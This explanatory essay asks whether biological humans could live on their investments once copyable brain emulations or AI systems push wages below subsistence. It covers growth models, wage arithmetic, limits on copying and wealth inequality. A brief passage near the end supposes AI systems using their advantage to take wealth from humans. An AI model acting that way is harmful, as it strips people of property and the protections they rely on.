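# Whether a Malthusian economy of brain emulations would leave biological humans a place to live

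## The emulation economy and what humans would need from it

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, and computers are cheap, an employer could run as many copies of a good worker as it had machines for, and competition could push pay down to the cost of running an em, which may be far less than the cost of feeding a person. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that biological humans could still live comfortably in such an economy. They would stop working and live on their investments, on an Earth that ems mostly leave alone. Critics answer that the law protecting those investments would not last, that machines would outbid humans for land and energy, or that a machine economy would ruin an environment it does not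 need.

### What an emulation is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulating a brain to moving an old program onto a new kind of computer. Engineers can do that without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as cells and synapses (the junctions between cells). If researchers knew how each kind of part responds to signals, they could scan one person's brain to record every part and its connections, then run the resulting model on a computer. The model should act as that person would, even if nobody understood why that arrangement of parts thinks.

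Emulating a brain takes three technologies: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a working model of every kind of brain cell. None was good enough when Hanson listed them for the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, though Hanson thought all three would probably be ready within about a century. The order in which they arrive matters to anyone who lives on a wage, because people can see the change coming and have time to buy assets if cheap computers come last, but it may arrive without warning if the cell models do.

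Of the technologies that brain emulation needs, computing is the furthest along. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes trial runs that approach the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Responding to excitement online, Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map records how many connections run between neurons, but not the strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells.

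Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one. A language model trained on somebody's diary might write like the diarist, but it would be a simulation, because it matches the outputs without reproducing what caused them. An emulation has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. This is why Hanson expects ems to want mostly what humans want, which would affect how they treat the humans around them.

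### Hanson's baseline

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that cheap ems have arrived and works out what would follow, using standard physics, economics and other social science. In the resulting baseline scenario many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few tall, dense, hot cities. Computer racks take up about half of a city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport take up the other half. The pipes draw in iced water, and the city's heat drives hot wind up into the clouds. Most of the ems descend from about a thousand unusually productive humans. (All the copies of one original make up a clan.)

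An em can run slower or faster than a human, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed, and the typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast. This speed is a large part of why ems live close together. Signal delays feel 1,000 times longer to them, so two typical ems can meet naturally in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres. A trip to another planet would also feel 1,000 times longer, which makes it intolerably slow. Humans therefore cannot count on ems leaving Earth and have to share it with them.

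Output doubles about once a month, compared with around every fifteen years in today's world economy. At that rate, the economy would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year. This feels calmer to the typical em, who experiences some 83 years in a calendar month. The era lasts perhaps one or two calendar years, and Hanson does not claim to foresee what follows.

The humans, meanwhile, have retired and live far from the cities. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but their total wealth grows fast. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), estimated that only about 2% of the book deals with biological humans. Hanson concedes that human outcomes are harder to predict than em ones, because humans are marginal to the economy he describes.

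Hanson describes roughly what the world would look like if ems were the first cheap machines able to replace human workers. When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson said that the scenario might not happen, but that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves its own book, and that this one meets that threshold. The baseline also assumes competitive markets and little regulation. If governments together rationed the copying of minds, the outcome would be different, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance.

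### What "Malthusian" means

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it presses on the food supply. In a Malthusian economy, the number of workers grows until wages only just cover a worker's upkeep. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes farming economies this way, with land scarce, labour dispensable and the marginal worker getting just enough to subsist. Better harvests brought no lasting relief because the population soon grew to match. Hanson's ems are in the same position, except that they need computers instead of food. Since factories can produce new workers as fast as they produce machines, output can double every month and leave the average em no richer. The em subsistence wage covers an em's hardware, energy, cooling and space. Human subsistence, the income a biological human needs for food, water, shelter and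 other necessities, is much higher, so a human would starve on the em subsistence wage, even though an em living on it need not be hungry, ill or in pain.

All of this concerns people who live by working. Landlords in Malthusian societies often lived very well, partly because labour was plentiful and cheap. Hanson in effect hopes that all biological humans can become rentiers, people who live on income from property instead of work. Terrible wages are therefore no objection to the survival claim. Hanson expects them and builds the scenario on them.

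### Workers that people can already copy

The wage argument depends on workers that can be copied cheaply, whether or not they began as human brains. A company that has trained an AI model can run a second copy as soon as it has the chips. Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI because, judging by the pace of AI research at the time, the field would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems appeared. That ordering now looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a fly, while Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five US workers delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people, and that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on AI safety strategy, concludes that emulation would play a large role mainly if a global moratorium on AI gave emulation time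 to mature, a scenario it rates unlikely.

Hanson still defends the em scenario. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he argues that no single team is likely to invent general AI in one leap, so ems would still find plenty of jobs whenever they came, and that the scenario stays relevant even if they earn only a tenth of world income at first. The question about humans can be addressed without settling that dispute, because it also arises with other kinds of AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting the next economy to run on AI, perhaps as emulations and perhaps "in more alien forms", and Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies the wage argument directly to artificial general intelligence.

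Substituting AI systems for ems leaves a human who loses work in the same financial trouble, but it could change what the new workers value. An em would remember a childhood and bring human habits of mind to questions of property, gratitude and the worth of a forest, whereas an AI system would have whatever aims its training gave it. Any argument that relies on the new workers being psychologically human therefore needs to be made separately for AI.

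### Four conditions

For humans to keep a place to live in either kind of economy, four things have to be true together:

1. They have an income that does not come from wages.
2. With that income they can keep or buy land and food.
3. The law that protects their property holds.
4. The air, water and temperature where they live stay within what a human body can bear.

These four conditions secure a habitat, meaning the land, air, water, temperature and food supply, whether natural or built, that keep biological humans alive. Each condition is necessary, as one can check by removing it while the other three hold.

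Humans would need an income even if the courts were honest, farmland were for sale and the air were clean. A person with no savings would have only labour to offer, and an employer would pay no more for it than an em or an AI system would cost. That person could not buy food, and a landlord could lawfully evict them. Hanson's claim that humans would be rich is about humans collectively, so it does not mean that people who own nothing would be rich.

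Even if everyone owned a decent portfolio and the courts enforced their ownership, machine industry might find a more profitable use for farmland than growing wheat. Rents and food prices would then rise, and if they rose faster than the portfolios, humans would be priced off the land even though their investments were growing and nobody had broken a law. The things a human body needs could become expensive even while computing and manufactured goods became almost free.

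The first two conditions depend on the third. A share or a land title is a claim that a court upholds, so an owner who cannot defend it by force depends entirely on the court. Expropriation (taking property without full compensation, by force or by law) could remove a person's income and farm at once. Hanson trusts the law mainly because ems would rely on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

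The fourth condition can fail while the other three hold. A family could own its valley, have money in the bank and have a court ready to hear any complaint of trespass, and still find the valley too hot to live in, because heat and air cross property lines. Money might help, since people can live in a sealed, cooled building. But the family would then need enough income to pay for the building and its energy supply for as long as the outside stays uninhabitable, which makes the first condition far harder to meet than if the family only had to buy food.

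The claim needs all four to hold, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. A strong argument that humans would be rich therefore can't make up for a weak one about the air. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90% chance of holding. If the four are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It is 60% if no two ever fail together and 90% if they only ever fail together. Some of the failures would plainly come together, since a government that seizes shares will probably seize farms too, so the chance would be above 60%.

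Even if a critic shows that one condition would fail, it does not follow that every human would lose, because some people would own more than others or live in places with more reliable courts or cooler summers. If only a wealthy tenth of humans kept their habitat, the outcome would be neither the comfortable retirement Hanson describes nor extinction. Critics and defenders can talk past each other when one side asks whether any humans would survive and the other asks whether most would.

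Hanson's era would last only about two calendar years, but humans would need food and tolerable air throughout it and in whatever came after. The institutions they rely on, such as pension funds and land registries, would also have to last, and these would age on em time. In a single calendar year, ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a thousand subjective years of politics and litigation, about as long as the time since the Norman Conquest.

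## How copying drives wages down to the cost of running a mind

Raising a human worker takes about twenty years, and parents rarely recover what they spend. A copied em can start work as soon as a factory delivers its hardware, and can pay for that hardware out of its wages. Hanson's 1994 argument for very low em wages starts from that difference.

### Copies bought on credit

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more ems like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's pay would cover some minimum standard of living.

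If an em lawyer earns well above the lowest wage it would accept, a lender can advance the price of a computer for a copy (and a robotic body, if the job needs one). The copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. Both the original and the copy can then make the same deal to create more copies. Each new lawyer lowers the going rate slightly, and copying continues until pay falls to the lowest amount that any capable em will accept.

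Most ems might refuse to copy themselves on such terms. Such reluctance keeps human wages up because the few people willing to work for very little can only work so many hours. But a single willing em can fill every vacancy in a profession with copies of itself. Hanson's argument therefore requires only a few willing ems, enough that they cannot conspire to keep pay high. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their jobs even while the total number of lawyers rises, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person. A lack of trained ems in an occupation only delays the fall in wages, since lenders can finance the training too.

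Lenders want borrowers who will repay, so they look for capable people who are content with the least. A copy starts with the same values as its original, whereas a child only partly takes after its parents, so an attitude that was rare among the first ems can soon become normal. Hanson does not expect this process to favour copying for its own sake, because ems lose money on copies that cannot earn their keep. Ems who make such copies lose ground over time to those who spend on copies, skills and rest only as far as it pays off. Caplan argued in Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

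The company that owns an AI model decides whether to run another copy, so nobody has to search for willing minds. The company has a reason to run one whenever the copy earns more than it costs.

### Where pay settles

Hanson broke the resulting wage into three parts in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium

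The premium is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job.

Suppose a job pays a human $40 an hour, an equally skilled em costs $0.50 an hour to run, and a human needs $2 for every hour worked in order to live. Suppose also that training an em for the job costs $200,000 and that a trained em works 10,000 hours. If there were only one em, its wage would have to include $20 an hour to cover the training. With a thousand copies sharing that cost, the training adds only two cents an hour to each copy's wage. A premium of five cents would bring the wage to $0.57.

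The wage keeps falling past $2, the lowest pay on which a human could live. At $2 an em still earns $1.43 more than it costs to supply one, so lenders keep funding copies. By the time pay settles at $0.57, a human who has kept the job earns less than a third of what it costs to stay alive. Pay might settle even lower, since Hanson notes that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per working hour as one that also rests for sixteen.

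Talent wouldn't protect a human's wages either. In a passage quoted in Caplan's Econlib review, *The Age of Em* argues that the usual wage premium for smarter or healthier workers should mostly vanish, because the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others. Jobs that need more training would still pay more, but only enough to cover the training. Lawyers would no longer be expensive, so an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than today's.

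### Why wages can rise for a long time first

For two centuries machines have taken over jobs while wages rose. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses a standard growth model to explain how the same process could later push wages down. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines able to do a human's job, U. Competition pays each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit makes possible.

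While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H. Anything that raises output per person, including better computers, raises wages. This fits recent history. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's falling share of output accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. In their model, though, further automation reduces wages once labour's share is low enough.

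In Hanson's model, investors start buying computers for human jobs once computers are so cheap that this use earns as much as ordinary uses of the same hardware. They then shift money between the two until the returns match. This ties the wage to the cost of owning a computer, which is the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. If interest rates stay constant and computer prices fall steadily, wages fall at the same rate as those prices. If prices halved every two years, a $40 wage would fall to $2 in under nine years. At the 13-fold yearly fall in AI costs that Epoch AI reports, the same drop would take about fourteen months.

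With what Hanson calls conservative numbers (labour's exponent at 0.25, other capital's at 0.5 and computer prices halving every two years), the economy's growth rate rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Output per worker still falls, because the number of machine workers grows even faster than output.

A second version of the model lets computers take over jobs gradually, starting where the human advantage is smallest. The transition could still be fast. If the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, provided that output per human grows by 22% a year during that time. Wages then fall almost as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has an upper limit, but could rise indefinitely if it has none.

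Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar rise and fall in a model where machines either can or cannot do each task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything a human worker can.) In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Until the fall, workers in such an economy would have had decades of evidence that automation raised their wages.

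### Barnett's equation

Barnett makes the case for AGI with an even simpler production function, Y = A · L^a · K^b, which leaves out the separate term for computers. The wage is the extra output from one more worker:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding workers lowers the wage unless something else changes. An AGI that can do any job counts as a worker. With a = 0.6 and capital fixed, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies the wage by 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.063, cutting it from $40 to about $2.50. The wage would reach $2 after an 1,800-fold rise in labour and $0.57 after a rise of about 41,000-fold. These increases are not extreme by Hanson's standards, because a few billion ems running at 1,000 times human speed would do roughly a thousand times the work of today's labour force.

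Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after AGI arrives, because the world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge task. But capital would not stay fixed, because AGI workers would build factories and railways. They would also improve technology. If b is 0.4, so that the exponents add up to 1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital leaves the wage at $40. If b is 0.3, because production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, the same increase cuts the wage to about $20.

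Those calculations assume that investors add capital and workers in equal proportion, which they have no reason to do. While the job pays $40 an hour, an em that costs $0.57 an hour earns seventy times its cost, and few factories could match that. Investors therefore put money into ems until ems are no better an investment than anything else. Total capital may grow the whole time, but capital per worker falls, and capital per worker sets the wage when the exponents add up to 1. With a bigger capital stock, investors create more ems before the wage reaches hardware cost, but the wage still gets there.

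Barnett gives a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. The 20-year estimate is lower partly because he thinks innovation could raise the productivity of labour faster than the growing number of workers reduces it. He does not expect this to last, since productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Free entry suggests that high wages would end much sooner, because they make it worth buying more copies and so can last only while chip factories fail to keep up with demand.

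### Is AI labour or capital?

Some critics reject the first step of Barnett's argument, counting AI as labour. They argue that AI is equipment that people buy and own, and that more equipment raises wages in the same equation. Tractors replaced farmhands without making the average worker poorer. The critics expect people to move up to managing teams of AI systems, and they doubt that an economy could keep growing after its customers had lost their wages.

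Earlier equipment raised wages because it needed people to operate it. As Trammell puts it in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and hands gain value when there are plenty of hammers. A machine that can do the whole job doesn't need a human operator. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models "artificial labour", which works like labour but can be owned and accumulated by investors like capital. Adding more of it reduces human labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human work, and raises that income if it is a poor one. The effect therefore depends on how completely AI can replace a person, whether or not it is called capital. In Hanson's model, investors also bought machine workers as assets, and wages still fell.

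Management partly protects some people from this fall in wages. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the rent of one machine, but a human who coordinates better than the AI can earn more because good coordination makes a whole team of machines more productive. In one plotted example, the coordinators keep their jobs, but their wages fall as the AI improves. Ems would weaken this protection, since the best human manager could become an em whose copies fill every management post.

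The loss of workers' spending is less of a problem than it seems, because ems and the owners of machines also spend and invest. Edhan and Hellman use the term "breakaway" for the point at which savings from capital and artificial labour can pay for all further automation without any savings from workers. Critics of Barnett's forecast are right that people could live well as owners, but he agrees, since the forecast covers only wages.

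### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from legal work.

Suppose an em drafts ten contracts in the time a human drafts one, and cleans two offices in the time a human cleans one. The human has a comparative advantage in cleaning, so there may well be cleaning work for humans. But an employer can pay an em $0.57 to clean two offices, and so will pay a human no more than about $0.28 to clean one, which is a seventh of the human's cost of living. In reply to the Ricardian argument, Barnett says comparative advantage shows that trade benefits both sides, but not that either side gains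 enough to live on.

The secretary earns a decent wage because the lawyer's hours are limited. If the lawyer could buy extra hours for $0.57 each, nobody would pay a slow typist much to save one. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the point to an economy with ever-growing computing power. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. If machines left some bottleneck work entirely to humans, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and eventually using machines for it would become worthwhile too. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a very large trading partner makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

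Humans may not get the work in which they have a comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that a firm can do better by giving AI a step at which a human is relatively better, if AI also does the neighbouring steps and the firm saves by running them together.

### Limits on copying and on pay

Hanson's argument assumes free entry, which ems or governments might prevent. In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. In 1994 he suggested that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers so that it could charge more and recover its training costs, much as software companies do. A family with no close rival could keep its price high, and a human doing the same job could then charge nearly as much. The same would be true if one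 company owned the only capable AI model. The rapid fall in AI prices suggests that no company is in that position now.

Hanson expects that a ban on copying in one country would only delay the change, because another country would allow it and people might copy in secret even where it was illegal. He also argues that delay would make the change more sudden, because hardware would keep getting cheaper. He would rather tax emulations and their copies and give the proceeds to whoever loses out. These payments would support incomes, but wages would still be low.

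Minimum wages would also be hard to enforce. Hanson told io9 that places with high minimums would lose business to places without them, and that people would be tempted to evade the law by secretly employing copies of themselves, so enforcement might have to be draconian. Nor would a minimum wage require anyone to hire a human. If a $15 minimum applied to ems too, a human would compete at $15 against a worker who may be faster and more skilled. If it applied only to humans, the employer could hire an em for $0.57. A law that protected human pay would have to reserve jobs for humans or cap the number of copies.

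### How low the floor could be

The figure of $0.57 assumes cheap hardware. During a rush to build ems or AI systems, scarce chips and high interest rates could make running one mind cost far more. In Restrepo's model, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and workers as a group earn at least as much as they would if AGI had never existed. Restrepo proves the claim about workers' earnings by imagining a small, representative group of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as they did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, their move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power grows faster than the number of humans.

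Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than its apparent conflict with Hanson and Barnett suggests. His proof fails if the AI economy bids for the land, energy and materials that workers in the zone also need. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of these resources. The guarantee also compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Korinek and Suh's model illustrates why. With a given stock of capital and labour, wages are the same under full automation as under none, and much higher in between. Workers near the peak could therefore lose most of their pay without falling below Restrepo's floor. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply that earns 10% of output, wages peak after about ten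 years and sink to the return on capital by year 25, even in a scenario where some tasks always remain for humans.

Expensive computing might hold wages up for a while. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar slowed from 48% around 2000 to 8% by 2013. But they also cite estimates that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns at first and then, possibly after a long adjustment, no more than other capital. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that even a fixed stock of computing power earns a lasting premium only if demand keeps reaching its capacity.

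### Work that machines cannot take

Wages could also hold up if some valuable work remains hard to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that physical tasks take ten million times as much computing power to automate as mental ones. In his numerical example, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Between those dates, labour keeps about half of all income. The long delay depends on computing power growing by only 22% a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over physical work after about 27 years. Labour would keep its share permanently only if some essential physical task were impossible to automate.

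People doing the work that is left can also help train AI to replace them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data about it. When tasks complement each other, the economy shifts towards tasks with little data, which humans still do. This may help wages at first, but doing those tasks generates data that makes AI better at them, and wages stagnate in the long run.

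A different kind of work may be safe because customers want a human to do it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls the products of such work "human-intrinsic" goods. Concertgoers, for example, pay partly for the human performers, even if a robot could play just as well. Korinek and Suh describe similar "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. In Hanson's growth model, if services that only humans can provide keep labour's exponent at 0.05 rather than letting it fall to zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with output.

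The best case for human wages rests on demand for human company and performance, which cheaper hardware does not undermine. But customers would have to keep spending a steady share of a fast-growing income on them. Other performers could not supply most of that money, so it would have to come from people and ems with income from property.

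## How humans without wages could live on their investments

An em that earns $0.57 an hour spends $0.50 of it on renting and running its hardware, and the rent goes to whoever owns the hardware. If humans own the hardware, or shares in the companies that do, they receive much of what ems earn. Humans who own enough could then live well on this income, even though workers earn almost nothing.

### The portfolio argument

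Hanson made this case in 1994 by treating the ability to earn wages as one asset among several. A typical worker might also own some shares and part of a house. Cheap ems would make a human's ability to work nearly worthless, but the economy would produce far more, which would raise the total value of all assets. Anyone who held each kind of asset in about the same proportion as everyone else would therefore gain more than they lost.

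Suppose a nurse's future wages are worth $600,000 today, and she also has $400,000 in a fund that holds a share of every asset in the economy. If ems wipe out her wages, the fund has to grow 2.5-fold to leave her as wealthy as before. If the fund grows with an economy that doubles every month, that takes about 40 days. A younger colleague with $950,000 in future wages and $50,000 in the fund needs twentyfold growth, which takes a little over four months. A colleague with no investments never recovers, however fast the economy grows.

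Humans' investments would have to include claims on what ems earn, because much of the new wealth would be the ems' ability to work, which free ems would own themselves. Humans could get these claims by lending ems the money to buy their hardware. Competition would push ems to accept loans that leave them little after repayment. To discourage default, Hanson suggests refusing credit to any em with a deliberate defaulter in its clan, or lending to a whole clan at once. The law would have to allow such terms.

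The link is more direct with AI systems, because a company that owns a model keeps the income from the model's work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that somebody with 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of its machine minds, and so receive 1% of its labour income.

### Rich owners and poor workers

Caplan, in *What the Future Holds*, summarized the idea as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon thought people would keep getting richer even as their numbers grew. In Caplan's version, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans also own land, capital and many robots, while the robots have only their wages.

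ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that this was really Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, as Karl Marx forecast, and that Marx's remedy would then be the right one. The division between capital and labour is the better one, because Caplan's slogan is true of humans only if nearly all of them own capital.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar economy in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and the law protects property well. All income then goes to the owners of capital, so even small savings become a fortune. People with no savings would need charity or redistribution.

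Bostrom thinks redistribution would be cheap, and the arithmetic supports this. Paying $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, which is about two thirds of the world's output today but only about 0.02% of an output 4,000 times as large.

He also describes a much poorer future, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*. Most humans there are idle rentiers who "eke out a marginal living on their savings" and cannot afford the medicine around them. They are poor because the population has grown and its capital has been divided among more and more heirs. *Superintelligence 18* replies that humans with some capital should do quite well unless they lose too much of it to theft or trickery, or multiply enormously. That seems right for Hanson's era, since no human population can double in a month. If growth later became very slow, large families could still divide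 a fortune into tiny shares.

### How fast savings would grow

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects asset values to double about as fast as the economy does. If they doubled every month and the owner spent nothing, $100,000 would become about $410 million in a year, because twelve doublings multiply it by 4,096.

People have to eat, so suppose that somebody spends a fraction c of their wealth at the start of each month and the rest doubles:

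wealth next month = 2 × (1 − c) × wealth this month

The world's wealth doubles over the same month, so the person's share of it falls by a fraction c. Their own wealth still grows as long as c is below one half. Someone who starts with $100,000 and spends 1% a month spends $1,000 in the first month and about $1.8 million in the twelfth. They end the year with $363 million and 89% of their original share. If they spent 10% a month, they would end with $116 million and 28% of their original share.

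This calculation assumes that the other owners spend almost nothing, because total wealth can grow as fast as the return only if owners reinvest nearly everything. If the average owner also spent 1% a month, the economy would grow slightly slower than the return, and someone who spent 1% would keep a constant share. An owner's share shrinks only if they spend a higher percentage than the average owner does.

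Humans might be good at keeping up. A typical em would live through 83 years between doublings, so its investments would return less than 1% per subjective year. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem small to fast ems and that slower people would be much more tempted to save. But an em clan that planned centuries ahead could save just as much.

Survival depends less on a person's share of wealth than on whether their money runs out. Suppose a person needs $2,000 at the start of each month. If their savings earn a return of r each month, the money will last forever as long as they start with at least $2,000 × (1 + r)/r.

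| Return on savings | Savings needed to spend $2,000 a month forever |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | about $493,000 |
| 45% a year | about $66,000 |
| doubling every month | $4,000 |

The middle row uses the growth rate that Hanson's model of machine intelligence gives with conservative numbers. This row matters because monthly doubling is disputed. Caplan, for example, rejected it in his Econlib review. The table also assumes that the cost of living stays the same, but it may rise if machines bid up the price of land.

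If investments double every month, people who start slightly above the threshold grow richer, while those slightly below it run out of money. Somebody with $5,000 has $6,000 after a month, $8,000 after two and $12,000 after three. Somebody with $3,900 has $3,800 after a month and cannot cover the sixth month's expenses. If wages collapse a year before returns take off, each person needs another $24,000 to get through that year, six times the $4,000 they would need afterwards.

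### When returns fall behind growth

Hanson's expectation concerns assets in general, and a particular person's assets could do much worse. If a portfolio doubled every two months in an economy that doubled every month, $100,000 would become $6.4 million in a year, while the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall to a sixty-fourth of its original size. The owner would still be rich by today's standards. Falling behind growth threatens survival when the assets barely grow, or when the price of necessities rises with the economy.

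Small investors tend to miss the fastest growth. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, notes that index funds do not track the whole economy and that nobody can index even all the start-ups in Silicon Valley. Fast-growing firms often need little outside money, so they have little reason to sell shares to the public. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They connect the rise to technology that outsiders cannot easily value. Small investors, unlike large ones, cannot pay experts to examine a secretive company, so they have to guess what it is worth.

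Large investors also have an advantage in markets open to everyone. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the biggest US university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could afford better managers. Cheap, good AI advice might narrow the gap. Bostrom suggests that a machine that can both fund and run a business might earn more than a human who can only supply the money. Humans could match that return only if a machine would manage their savings faithfully and at almost no cost.

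Some common assets would gain little from the boom. A bond that pays 4% a year still pays 4% when everything else is doubling monthly, and a pension fixed in dollars doesn't grow either. A family house produces nothing that a robot factory needs. Much of its price reflects the building and the jobs nearby, which is why the $411,000 price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise, but they note that share prices may fall during the transition, which could hurt shareholders who had to sell then.

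A reader of their essay objected, citing Beren, that AI systems would end up owning the capital and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. That wouldn't necessarily make humans poor, because their wealth could grow even as their share shrank if total wealth grew fast enough. The objection is stronger if AI systems use their advantage to take wealth from humans as well as to create more of their own.

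### Who owns enough

Hanson himself warns that once robots do nearly all the work, humans without "sufficient assets, insurance, or charity could starve". A large part of humanity is in that position or close to it. Just over 41% of adults have less than $10,000 in wealth, down from nearly 75% in 2000, according to the latest figures from the Swiss bank UBS, reported by Fortune (2026). Brandspur's *Global Wealth Inequality Deepens As 1.6% Of Adults Control 48% Of World* (2026), which draws on an earlier UBS report, says the poorest 1.55 billion adults own 0.6% of the world's wealth. Madhyamam's *World Inequality Report 2026 finds 0.001% own three times wealth of half* reports that the richest tenth own about three quarters of the total.

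US adults have an average wealth of $696,277, as Fortune reports, but the median adult has $68,998. That is just above the $66,000 required in the table above at a return of 45% a year, but not all of it would earn that return, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate.

Ownership of shares is more lopsided still. Trammell and Patel give these figures for US households in 2023:

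| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| richest 1% | 54% |
| next 9% | 39% |
| next 40% | 6% |
| poorest 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock, and about a quarter have no net wealth. The typical American is therefore very far from holding the representative portfolio that Hanson's argument depends on.

Wages still support most of these people. Pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, a share that has declined slowly since about 1970. Workers have not yet lost income on anything like the scale Hanson describes, so they still have time to buy assets out of their pay.

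### Buying in before wages fall

In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify early by putting money into mutual funds and real estate and by saving more. For people with no savings, he proposed selling a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares. A 25-year-old cleaner might give up 10% of her pay for life and receive a stake in a global fund today. She could get a good deal while buyers expected people to keep earning wages for decades, but once buyers took ems or AI seriously they would offer her very little. Hanson also predicted that many people would fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake.

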